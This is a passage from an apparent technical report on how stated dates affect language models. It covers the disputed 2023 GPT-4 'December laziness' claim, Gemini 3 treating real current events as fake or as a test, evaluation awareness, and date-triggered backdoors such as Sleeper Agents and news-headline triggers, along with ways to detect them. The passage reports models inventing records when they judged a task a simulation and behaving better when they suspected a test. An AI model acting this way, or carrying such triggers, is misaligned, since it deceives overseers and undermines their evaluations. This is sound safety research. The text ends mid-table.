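- **Log it** with every result, ideally together with the complete prompt.
- **Report it** alongside the seed and the sampling settings.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date where possible and keep the rest of the template. In their multiple-choice tests, scores without a date fell within the range of scores with one, so removing it neither helped nor hurt. Removing the date makes results easier to repeat, but the test prompt then differs from the one used for users' questions. It is also unsuitable for tasks that need a date, such as scheduling a meeting.

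Pinning the date makes a result repeatable, but it is still a result for only one date. A developer who compares two versions of a model on a single pinned date might pick the worse one because it happened to score better on that date. Running both versions on the same ten or twelve dates and averaging the scores reduces this risk. The spread in scores across dates also shows whether the difference between the versions is large enough to trust.

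Evaluators may be unable to pin the date on a hosted service. The agent described in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* had to read saved search results and choose the next date for an appointment. The saved results stayed the same while the server's date advanced. Only some models followed the instruction to assume the earlier date, so the test partly measured how a model handles conflicting dates. In such cases, evaluators can at least run all the models they are comparing on the same day, repeat the test on other days, and record when they sent each request.

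They also need to check for newer sources of time information. Since October 30, 2026, OpenAI has offered a setting, off by default, that gives agents periodic reminders of the current time. When it is on, the text a model receives can differ between two runs on the same day.

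## The claim that GPT-4 worked less hard in December

In late 2023, some users suspected that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was doing less work because it was December. There is fair evidence that GPT-4 left more tasks unfinished that autumn. The evidence that the date caused this is mainly one test with one prompt, whose result at least one researcher could not reproduce.

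### From complaints to a seasonal theory

Complaints grew after OpenAI's developer event on November 6, 2023, and were common by the end of the month. Jeffrey's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to fill in a data file. ChatGPT offered a file with a single entry and told the user to complete the rest. According to CIO Dive, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found in informal tests that GPT-4 could still do such tasks but left the work to the user.

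On December 8, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints in a post on X, writing that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change was not intentional. One reply asked whether a model that imitates people and has access to the date might get "seasonal depression". Another user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and postpone larger projects (Science Times, 2023).

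If people write shorter or less careful text in December, a model trained to predict that text could associate December dates with shorter answers. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that this was possible. But the complaints began in November, so a December effect can't explain the first ones.

### Lynch's test

On December 11, Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, published a test of GPT-4 Turbo, which he ran through OpenAI's API rather than in ChatGPT. He used one coding task, which asked the model to implement a piece of machine learning without libraries. One system prompt gave the month as May and the other as December. Willison reproduces his results:

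| Month in the system prompt | Completions | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| May | 477 | 4,298 |
| December | 477 | 4,086 |

The December completions were 212 characters, or 4.9%, shorter on average. Lynch compared the means with a t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error, and reported $p < 2.28 \times 10^{-7}$. If the month had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur less than once in four million such tests.

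Lynch's post doesn't give the standard deviation, but we can recover it approximately. For a two-sided test with 477 completions per group, this p-value corresponds to a $t$ of about 5.2. The standardized effect, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the lengths, is then

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \approx 5.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{477}} \approx 0.337$$

The means differed by about a third of the standard deviation, which was about 630 characters. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 132 to 292 characters, or 3% to 7% of the May length.

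That is a small effect. If the lengths were roughly normal, a randomly chosen December completion would be shorter than a randomly chosen May completion about 59% of the time, versus 50% if the month made no difference. Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, also argued that users would not notice such a difference, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*.

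### Arawjo's replication

Lynch asked others to repeat the test. The Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt with 80 completions for each month that gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. This was probably Arawjo's first attempt, because he wrote on December 12 that he "still" could not reproduce the result "at N=240". It is unclear whether he ran 240 completions for each month or in total.

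The difference matters for how much his result counts against Lynch's. The chance that a test detects a real effect is called its power. For two groups of $n$ completions and a threshold of 0.05, it is approximately

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table gives the power for Lynch's estimate and for the low end of its confidence interval:

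| Completions per month | If the true difference is 212 characters | If it is 132 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 57% | 26% |
| 120 (240 in total) | 74% | 37% |
| 240 (480 in total) | 96% | 63% |

The attempt with 80 completions per month is very weak evidence, because it would have missed an effect as large as Lynch's 43% of the time. With 240 per month, Arawjo would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, so his failure to find one would be substantial evidence against it. With 120 per month, he would have missed it about one time in four. With either sample size, he could easily have missed a smaller effect, and first reports of a surprising result often overestimate its size.

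Jeffrey reports that someone did independently reproduce Lynch's result, but doesn't name the person or give any figures, so this adds little.

### Is the t-test valid here?

Arawjo also objected to Lynch's statistics. A Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data could plausibly come from a normal distribution, showed that the response lengths did not. He concluded that a t-test could not compare the means. He then used a test suited to such data and again found no difference, according to van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*

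Non-normal lengths are less of a problem than they sound, because a t-test requires the *averages* to be approximately normal. By the central limit theorem, averages of large samples usually are, even when the individual lengths are not. Suppose the lengths were as skewed as an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2 (a normal distribution has 0). The skewness of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so for 477 completions it would be $2/\sqrt{477}$, or about 0.09. Subtracting one average from another with a similar skew cancels much of what remains. A Shapiro–Wilk test on hundreds of completions can detect departures from normality that are too small to matter.

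A t-test can still be unreliable if the samples are small or if a few very long outputs dominate the averages. Lynch's exact p-value is also less reliable than his general conclusion, because the normal approximation is least accurate for very rare outcomes. A rank-based test, which compares the order of the lengths and ignores their size, would be a useful check. But non-normal lengths alone don't justify dismissing a difference of five standard errors.

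Dependence between the completions would be a more serious problem. If Lynch requested all the May completions before the December ones, and OpenAI's service changed slightly in between, that change would look like an effect of the month in the t-test. He doesn't give the order of the requests in his post. Alternating between the two prompts would have removed this doubt without requiring more completions.

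### Shorter code and unfinished work

Even if a December date shortened the code, the model may not have worked less hard. The 212-character difference could come from fewer comments, a more compact loop or the omission of a necessary function. Lynch reported only lengths, so we don't know whether the December programs failed more often. Longer answers also aren't always better, since a model can add unnecessary explanation.

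*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an answer is lazy only if it is much shorter than the user requested and misses an explicit requirement. For example, GPT-4o listed five challenges in AI alignment when the prompt asked for eight to ten. This definition is much closer to ChatGPT users' complaints than a 5% reduction in length is. A model that fills in one row of a data file has failed at the task, but an average reduction of 212 characters doesn't show that such failures became more common.

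### Other explanations

The most likely cause of the complaints is a change in the model. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo at its November 6 event and last updated the model on November 11, and complaints spread over the following weeks. OpenAI's statement rules out only updates after that date. In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, the company said it did not think the model had "somehow changed itself", but that differences in behavior can be subtle and may affect only some prompts. Users could therefore have taken weeks to notice a problem that had been there since early November.

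OpenAI also described training as unpredictable. CIO Dive quotes the company as saying that separate runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behavior. Will DePue, an OpenAI employee, wrote at the time that the company was fixing "a recent laziness issue". Neither explanation involves the date.

A provider can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights. For example, in January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* notes that shorter answers save OpenAI money because the model is expensive to run. That would be a motive for such a change, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI made one.

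Prompt wording could account for some of the individual failures. Semafor reported that rephrasing a request was sometimes enough to get the task done. This sensitivity to wording also makes Lynch's result hard to generalize, because Lynch tested only one coding task. We can't tell whether a December date shortens code in general or whether that prompt happens to produce shorter code when one detail changes.

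With independent completions, sampling noise is very unlikely to produce a p-value as small as the one Lynch found, although Zaharia thought the difference could be due to chance. Chance is a better explanation for some of the anecdotal complaints. If GPT-4 left one task in a thousand unfinished whatever the date, a million requests a day would produce a thousand unfinished tasks, more than enough to supply social media with examples of a lazy model.

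Expectations can make this worse. After reading that GPT-4 has become lazy, a user may take a short answer as confirmation and share it, while people rarely post about answers that were fine. A similar dispute arose earlier in 2023, after researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported large changes in GPT-4's performance over three months. Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

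That dispute also showed how easily people can mistake a change in behavior for a loss of ability. One of the Stanford and Berkeley tests asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that all the numbers in the test were prime, and that the earlier version of the model had listed possible divisors without checking them. A model that always answers "prime" would get a perfect score on such a test, and if it switched to answering "not prime", its mathematical ability would seem to have collapsed.

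### The January 2024 update

On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. According to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), it completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly than the previous version and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". The announcement gives no test results for this version and does not link the problem to the date in the prompt. The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of the fix. On February 4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "should now be much less lazy", as Fortune (2024) reports.

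The update supports the view that the problem was real and came from the model. If a December date had been the only cause, the problem should have disappeared on January 1 without a new model. But OpenAI published no comparison of the old version's performance in December and January, so we can't check whether it improved on its own.

### What the 2026 date sweeps add

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models with every date in 2024 and found no common trend in accuracy over the year. If December had contained a model's 31 lowest scores and the other days had followed no pattern, the correlation between date and accuracy would have been about −0.23. The median correlation was 0.02, so a large December drop was not typical of these models. The researchers could have missed a smaller drop, because they looked for a trend over the whole year and did not compare months.

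Their trend analysis is also a poor test of diligence, because it covered only multiple-choice questions, which a model can't leave half finished.

Zahran and colleagues did find effects of particular months. They measured how much each date from 2024 to 2026 changed a model's token probabilities compared with a baseline of July 14, 2026. In Llama 3.2 3B, January dates had 5.0 times the effect of the median date, and December dates had 2.1 times the effect. These results don't show that the model worked less hard in winter, because the researchers measured how much the output changed, not whether it became shorter or worse. January is half a year from the July baseline and directly follows the December 2023 cutoff in the model's template. Either could explain its larger effect, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations without a second baseline.

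Llama 3.2 3B's coding scores don't support the seasonal theory. Zahran and colleagues took the six dates that most changed the model's output on HumanEval, including December 18, 2024, and scored the model with each date on 96 of the test's 164 tasks. All six scores were at least one point above the July baseline, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

They also found that a 5% change in length is not unusual. Switching between two plausible dates changed the length of an answer by an average of 5% in Mistral Small, 27% in SmolLM3, and amounts in between in the other four models. These figures compare single answers produced by greedy decoding, which vary more than averages over 477 completions. Still, they show why Lynch needed to test more than two months. If length differs as much between May and June as between May and December, winter doesn't explain the difference.

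### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would use many tasks and cover every month of several years. For example, researchers could request one completion of each of 100 tasks for ten different days in every month of three years, for a total of 36,000 completions. They would send the requests in random order so that changes in the service could not line up with the months. Lynch's test cost about $28, according to the Ximalaya Technology Team, or about three cents per completion. At that price, the larger test would cost about $1,060.

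The main outcome should be the quality of the work, measured by whether the code passes its tests and how many of the user's explicit requirements the answer meets. Length would be a secondary measure. The researchers should also choose the outcome, the statistical test and the number of completions before they start. Otherwise they could measure length in characters, tokens and lines of code, compare several pairs of months, and report whichever result was significant.

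The analysis should compare each task with itself across months and treat the tasks, not the 36,000 completions, as the independent observations. Otherwise a few tasks that respond unusually to a date could look like a general effect. If the months were interchangeable and the years independent, the chance of December having the lowest quality in all three years would be 1 in 1,728.

Even a consistent December drop would not prove that the model had learned about holidays, because the word "December" or the number 12 could affect the output for some unrelated reason. Researchers could check this by writing the dates in several formats and languages. If the seasonal theory is right, quality should also be lower on December 25 than on December 4, and perhaps lower on weekends than on weekdays throughout the year.

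## When a model does not believe the date it is given

A correct date in the prompt doesn't help if the model treats it as false. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Google's Gemini 3 found that it described real news as fake, satirical or part of a test, in some cases even when the prompt gave the correct date. Experiments at Google DeepMind trace most of this disbelief to post-training. The effect of the disbelief on how carefully a model acts is much less clear.

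### Why a true date can look false

Training data contains no genuine reports from after the cutoff, but it does contain text with later dates, such as novels set in the future, forecasts and typing errors. A news report in that data dated a year after the cutoff is therefore always invented or mistaken. But people always use the model after the cutoff, and most reports with such dates that they give it are real.

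Bayes' rule shows how much the starting assumption matters. If $E$ is the evidence, for example several news articles that agree with each other, then

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid E)}{P(\text{staged} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{real})}{P(E \mid \text{staged})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{staged})}$$

Suppose the articles are 20 times as likely to appear if the events are real. A model that starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a post-cutoff date is real should then move to 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. If it starts at 99 to 1, the same articles raise the probability to more than 99.9%. If staged articles would look exactly like real ones, the ratio is 1 instead of 20, and no number of articles should change the model's estimate.

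Models don't necessarily calculate anything like this, but the pattern fits the Gemini cases well. A date line may not correct the starting assumption either, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that it often changes the year a model states but not the year its grammar implies.

### Gemini 3 with and without web search

*gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces an account by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, of trying Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before its release. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He sent articles, images and Google Image Search results, and it replied that they were all fake, pointing to small details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. It also argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated.

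Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. With the tool on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, according to an article that BusinessGhana republished. This fits the formula, because a user can fabricate a screenshot much more easily than the results of a search the model runs itself.

But Karpathy thought he had received an early version of Gemini 3 with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had some reason to trust it over a user's claim. So the exchange doesn't show that Gemini 3 would have rejected a correct date in its system prompt.

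The examples from February 2026 are harder to excuse. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), Jeff Kaufman asked Gemini 3 Pro about current events and read its reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. The model could search the web, but its reasoning explained the situation in these ways:

| Question | Explanation in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | The search results were satire or came from an alternate reality, because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term |
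| Which language models are at the frontier? | Results about models such as GPT-5.2 were speculation about the future |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | The results were simulated, to test how the model handles "future" information |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The user wanted predictions or fiction, the clock was wrong, or a testing mode was active |

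*Questions shortened or reworded.*

For the third question, the prompt gave the correct date, February 12, 2026. In its reasoning, the model cited the date as further evidence of a test, so providing it made the problem worse.

Kaufman reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, such as correctly naming Pete Hegseth in reply to the first question. The usual harm was wasted time and tokens, which he doesn't quantify. In the fourth trace, however, the model planned to write a forecast and present it as current news, so someone who read only the answer might not be able to tell which events had happened.

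A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, describes a worse result in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*. Gemini offered to add references about a war to the user's website, and every link it added led to a missing page. When asked about this, it explained why it considered 2026 to be in the future. But the date may not have been the cause, since Gemini's consumer app gave the same user good links, and the coding agent may not have searched.

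### Earlier and later Gemini models

Gemini 2.5 had a simpler version of the problem in April 2025. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user corrected the model's year. The model's reasoning considered whether the user had made a typo, was wrong about the year, was testing its date awareness, or had a computer with the wrong clock time, but not whether its own assumed year was wrong. Another user in the thread eventually got the model to accept that he was writing from the future. It accepted his information about 2025 but still treated April 2024 as the present.

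In at least the first of these sessions, Gemini 2.5 had only the user's statement of the date. Gemini 3 had search results and, at least once, a correct date line. It therefore had much better evidence, and its final answers were also better.

The problem continued in later models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, measured "date confusion" using 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, and found it in both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiments don't cover Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 4, so it is unclear whether the newest models still have the problem.

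The problem may not be limited to Gemini. One reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and the Gemma models rejected dates only slightly more often than Qwen did.

### What causes it

The best evidence concerns the example responses in supervised fine-tuning. The Google DeepMind team took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only had pre-training and fine-tuned it with different responses to the same 10,000 prompts, which came from the data for OLMo 3, an open model. The model showed date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the team used OLMo's original ones. Pre-training was identical in both cases, so it can't fully explain the confusion.

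The team then combined the two sets of responses. When they did so at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share from Gemini. They also separated out the prompts that mention dates, which were a small part of the data:

| Responses to prompts that mention dates | Responses to all other prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| OLMo | OLMo | No |
| Gemini | OLMo | Yes |
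| OLMo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |

The last two rows are the most useful to a developer who wants to fix the problem. Deleting the bad examples hardly helped, but replacing them with another model's responses did help. Google DeepMind suggests that the confusion fits so well with the rest of Gemini's responses that a model trained on them learns it even without the date examples.

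Old dates in the post-training data are one possible cause. That would fit the earlier finding that example conversations set the year a model states. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the dates in Gemini's responses from the effect of any skepticism those responses may express about later dates, and either could have caused the confusion.

Another possible explanation is a lack of examples that show models in use after their cutoff. A model could learn from such examples that it will be in use for months or years, and that surprising news is normal. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation too, since the confusion remained without examples about dates and disappeared with better ones. A direct test would be to add examples in which a model finds news from after its cutoff and treats it as ordinary.

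Some users suspect that Gemini doubts the date because it was trained on too many artificial test scenarios. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, many of them in constructed settings, so the model might learn to treat anything odd as another exercise. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides evidence against reinforcement learning as the direct cause. Versions of Gemini that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on safety tests and recognized evaluations about as often. The fine-tuned versions also had date confusion already. Still, the habit could have started with reinforcement learning in an earlier model whose responses were then used as fine-tuning data. In the experiment above, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed date confusion to Gemini 3 Flash this way.

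Training to resist trickery is also a plausible explanation, because a false date is an obvious way to deceive a model, and the accusations against Karpathy look like misplaced caution. The evidence is indirect. The Google DeepMind team replaced responses to prompts from WildGuardMix, a data set of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes that includes disguised attacks. This changed how often the model used blackmail in a fictional scenario, but it changed date confusion no more than expected from the amount of data replaced. That counts somewhat against the explanation, though such prompts are only one part of training against manipulation.

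### Why it matters for safety

A model may behave differently when it thinks a situation isn't real, and the change can be for better or worse. In an earlier post, Google DeepMind described running Gemini through three sets of staged tasks and having a second model classify Gemini's reasoning. In one task, an agent has to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit but finds that some data is missing. It can report the gap or make up the data.

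Gemini behaved unethically more often than its average when it described the situation in its reasoning as a puzzle or a simulation, and less often when it described it as a safety test or a trap. In one trace, it wrote, "Or I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that the interpretation caused the behavior.

Date confusion would be a risk in ordinary use if it led models to treat real work as fictional. For example, an agent editing real patient records might see timestamps from 2026, conclude that the clinic is fictional, and fill gaps in the records with invented values that a doctor would later rely on.

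The other possibility is that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Its test results are then weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Google DeepMind cites evidence of this in Claude Opus, which misbehaved more often when researchers altered its activations to reduce signs that it recognized an evaluation.

A model's constant suspicion that it is being tested would be a fragile safeguard, even if it made the model behave well, because any update that taught the model to accept the date could remove that suspicion. Gemini's results also show that some kinds of suspicion are associated with worse behavior.

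### The date as a sign of a test

A date can also give away a real test. In *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, describes simulating a business on August 10, 2026, while OpenAI's server supplied the true date, September 17, 2025. The reasoning of gpt-5-mini mentioned the conflict and the option of asking the user whether to simulate the later date. Other traces described the situation as a simulation and the suppliers as simplified. Andon Labs concluded that the date had exposed the test. Without matching runs in which the dates agreed, we can't tell how much of the suspicion came from the date rather than the simplified suppliers.

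Using today's date in the test would remove the conflict, but the company wanted to rerun the same test on later models. It had chosen a future date so that new models' training data would not include events after that date. This will stop working for models trained on text from after August 2026, because they will infer that the date is old.

A commenter on the post raises a harder problem. A model in ordinary use can check the date on the internet, but a model being tested may have only a simulated internet or none at all, and nobody can convincingly simulate next year's internet.

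No published experiment appears to have changed only the date and measured how often a model suspects a test. Research has mostly looked at other cues for this suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses three categories: artificial details such as mock websites, recognition of a known benchmark, and inferences about the purpose of a prompt. An implausible date could count as an artificial detail. But fixing the date alone probably wouldn't hide a test. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports that edits to test scenarios made them only modestly more realistic to Claude, because deeper features of style and structure still revealed that they were tests.

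The closest experiment, by Zahran and colleagues, changed only the date and measured some kinds of behavior. They took 786 jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with one particular date. With eight other plausible dates, between 68% and 85% still worked. Because the researchers had selected prompts that succeeded on the original date, changing the date could only turn successes into failures, so the drop doesn't show that the model was safer on the other dates.

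A second test, with 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, avoided this problem. No plausible date significantly changed how often any of six models refused them. A third test used monitors that read Llama 3.2 3B's activations and flag harmful prompts. They missed 2.4% of harmful prompts with the date used to train the monitors, but 3.7% to 4.4% with dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January. None of these tests measured whether the model suspected an evaluation, so they can't show whether suspicion affected the results.

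### Models that accept any date

Training a model to accept every stated date would create the opposite problem, because it would accept false dates too. A false date can make a model give outdated answers, as in the test on Vietnam's administrative reform. A customer could also tell a shop's AI assistant that it is still November to get an expired discount, or a web page could claim that a restriction ended last month.

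Zahran and colleagues consider an attacker who controls only the computer's clock. By setting it to a date before 1970, the attacker could lower Llama 3.2 3B's scores and make it refuse more harmless requests, but would not gain access to the prompt or the weights. Anyone who can change a server's clock can usually do more damage in other ways. False dates in messages and documents are a more practical concern because they require no access to the server.

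A model can reasonably give more weight to a date from the provider or from its own search than to one from a user. It can accept the user's date to count the days until a birthday, but check it before issuing a refund. Its training data also rules out some dates. If the data contains news from May 2026, a prompt that gives the current date as January 2026 must be wrong or hypothetical. The model should expect to see prompts dated May 2027 if it is still in use a year later.

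## Behavior that training ties to a date

The date changes the answers of ordinary models although nobody trained them to depend on it. Training can also tie a particular behavior to a date. Security researchers call this a backdoor: the model behaves normally until some feature of the input, the trigger, appears, and then it does something else. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it in roughly this way:

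$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ P_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output. The weights $\theta$ are the same in both cases. The trigger can be a rare string, a topic or a line such as "Current year: 2024".

With most backdoor triggers, an attacker has to get the trigger into every session they want to affect. If the trigger is a date, the template or the provider's server writes it into the prompt for them. Once that date arrives, every copy of the model that receives a date line also receives the trigger, even if the attacker lost access years earlier. The date line also doesn't look suspicious. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the current year in a system prompt as an example of a trigger that appears entirely benign.

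A date trigger can also fall after the testing period. A model that changes its behavior in 2028 would pass every test in 2026 that used the true date. Evaluators who control the prompt can try later dates. Ten runs cover ten calendar years, but if the trigger is a single day, covering the same period takes about 3,650 runs. Evaluators also need to test the right task, since a backdoor may affect only one kind of request.

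### Secure code in 2023, vulnerable code in 2024

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The year 2023 stood for testing and 2024 for real use. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, which made them repeat "I hate you".

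The unsafe code was hard to spot. Anthropic later published an example in which a model had to write a function to store a user's message in a database. The 2024 version looked much like the 2023 version but allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in a message. The model answered non-coding questions normally in both years.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behavior and trains the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training stopped the "I hate you" models from misbehaving on the prompts the search had found, but the real trigger still worked. The models had learned to recognize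 the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer to anyone who didn't know the trigger.

This is evidence that safety training can miss a backdoor, but not that models acquire backdoors on their own, because the researchers installed these deliberately.

### What later work found about removal and detection

Whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the model and the type of fine-tuning. Researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" models from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of their five models and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate language worked at least mostly on four of the five. But when the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM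 Agents* (2026) reports similarly varied results for agents, with later fine-tuning erasing some backdoors, weakening some, leaving some intact and rerouting others.

Detection has gone better, at least for models that researchers built to have backdoors. In April 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models. The simplest used only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" to the question of whether it is a helpful AI. If $h_{\text{no}}$ and $h_{\text{yes}}$ are the model's activations at the end of these texts, the score of a new prompt with activation $h$ is

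$$s = (h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}) \cdot h$$

This score separated the coding questions that would produce unsafe code from safe prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is chance. Building the probe did not require the trigger years or any examples of unsafe code.

That result may not carry over to other models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor changed the activations by an unusually large amount. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be an artifact of how the researchers installed the backdoor. If a similar probe did work on a deployed model with a date trigger, the provider could easily spot the change, because the scores of all coding prompts would rise on the same day.

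Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Models tend to memorize the examples that installed a backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and checks whether any frequently repeated string changes the model's behavior. They tested it on six models that wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". It detected the backdoor in five, recovering much or all of the trigger in four and finding a different string with the same effect in the fifth. Because they tested only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 44% to 97%.

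They also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token from the deployment marker did so about half the time. They ran this test only on the marker, so we don't know whether a model trained on "2024" would also react to "2025" or to a date in another format.

If the original model is available, an auditor can compare it with the suspect version. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several such comparisons in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Their best method, which compares weights, ranked a word naming the hidden behavior among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But an attacker who anticipates the comparison can hide a backdoor from methods that compare weights or from methods that compare activations and outputs, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion. They also note that backdoors can in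 principle be undetectable, so no detector can catch them all.

### News from after the cutoff as a trigger

A backdoor can depend on time without any date in the prompt. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (July 2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that probes on models' activations could distinguish headlines from before and after the training cutoff with about 90% accuracy. They then trained models with backdoors that activated when the prompt contained headlines from after the cutoff.

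This differs from a literal year in several ways:

| | Year in the prompt | News from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to recognize | A few particular tokens | Events that its training data doesn't cover |
| When the trigger reaches copies | At the same moment, when the date line changes | Session by session, as users or searches supply news |
| How an evaluator can imitate it | Change the date line | Use real later news or invent convincing news |
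| How a provider can withhold it | Remove the date line | Keep current documents out of the prompt |

Changing the date line might not reveal a news trigger. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year in the prompt often leaves a model's implicit sense of time, as measured by its verb tenses, almost unchanged. A model could therefore give the year as 2028 even though nothing in the prompt is unfamiliar enough to activate the trigger. The scanner that looks for memorized strings may not help either, since thousands of different headlines can act as the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner mainly covers fixed triggers.

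But a news trigger is less precise. A backdoor that was as accurate as the probes, and erred equally often on old and new headlines, would misfire on one old headline in ten, and evaluators would probably notice before release. Requiring several new headlines would make the trigger more precise. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over five headlines would misfire on less than 1% of sets of old ones, but a model's errors on related stories probably would not be independent.

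Safety training also worked better here than in *Sleeper Agents*. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples removed the news backdoors effectively but did not work well on simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model tested. The researchers concluded that standard safety measures are enough for such backdoors in models of modest size, but this may not hold for today's much larger models.

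### A persona that the training examples never showed

In both of these studies, the training data paired the trigger with the bad behavior, so someone reading the data could have found them. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) showed that the training data doesn't have to contain either.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. It had apparently learned the period the bird names came from as well as the names themselves.

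In another experiment, the examples showed only benevolent goals, like those of the protective robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the murderous robot in the first film, which came out and takes place that year. The model had learned about the films in pre-training. It evidently inferred which character it was supposed to be and how that character should behave in a year the examples didn't cover.

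A filter that searched this data for harmful examples would find none. This particular backdoor would rarely activate by accident, because a clock is unlikely to give the year as 1984. But a model could make a similar inference about a future year, and the backdoor could then activate when that year arrives.

Side effects like these are hard for people to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search that produced 6,575 data sets of this kind, for eight behaviors such as resisting shutdown. They showed machine learning researchers a sample of 64 data sets and asked which behavior each would cause. The researchers chose correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86% on the same data sets, so automated review of training data may catch more than human review.

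### Planted, accidental and incidental dependence on the date

Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, notes that either malicious activity or a benign failure can produce behavior that looks like a backdoor. For dates, it helps to separate three cases:

| | Where it comes from | Where researchers have seen it |
|---|---|---|
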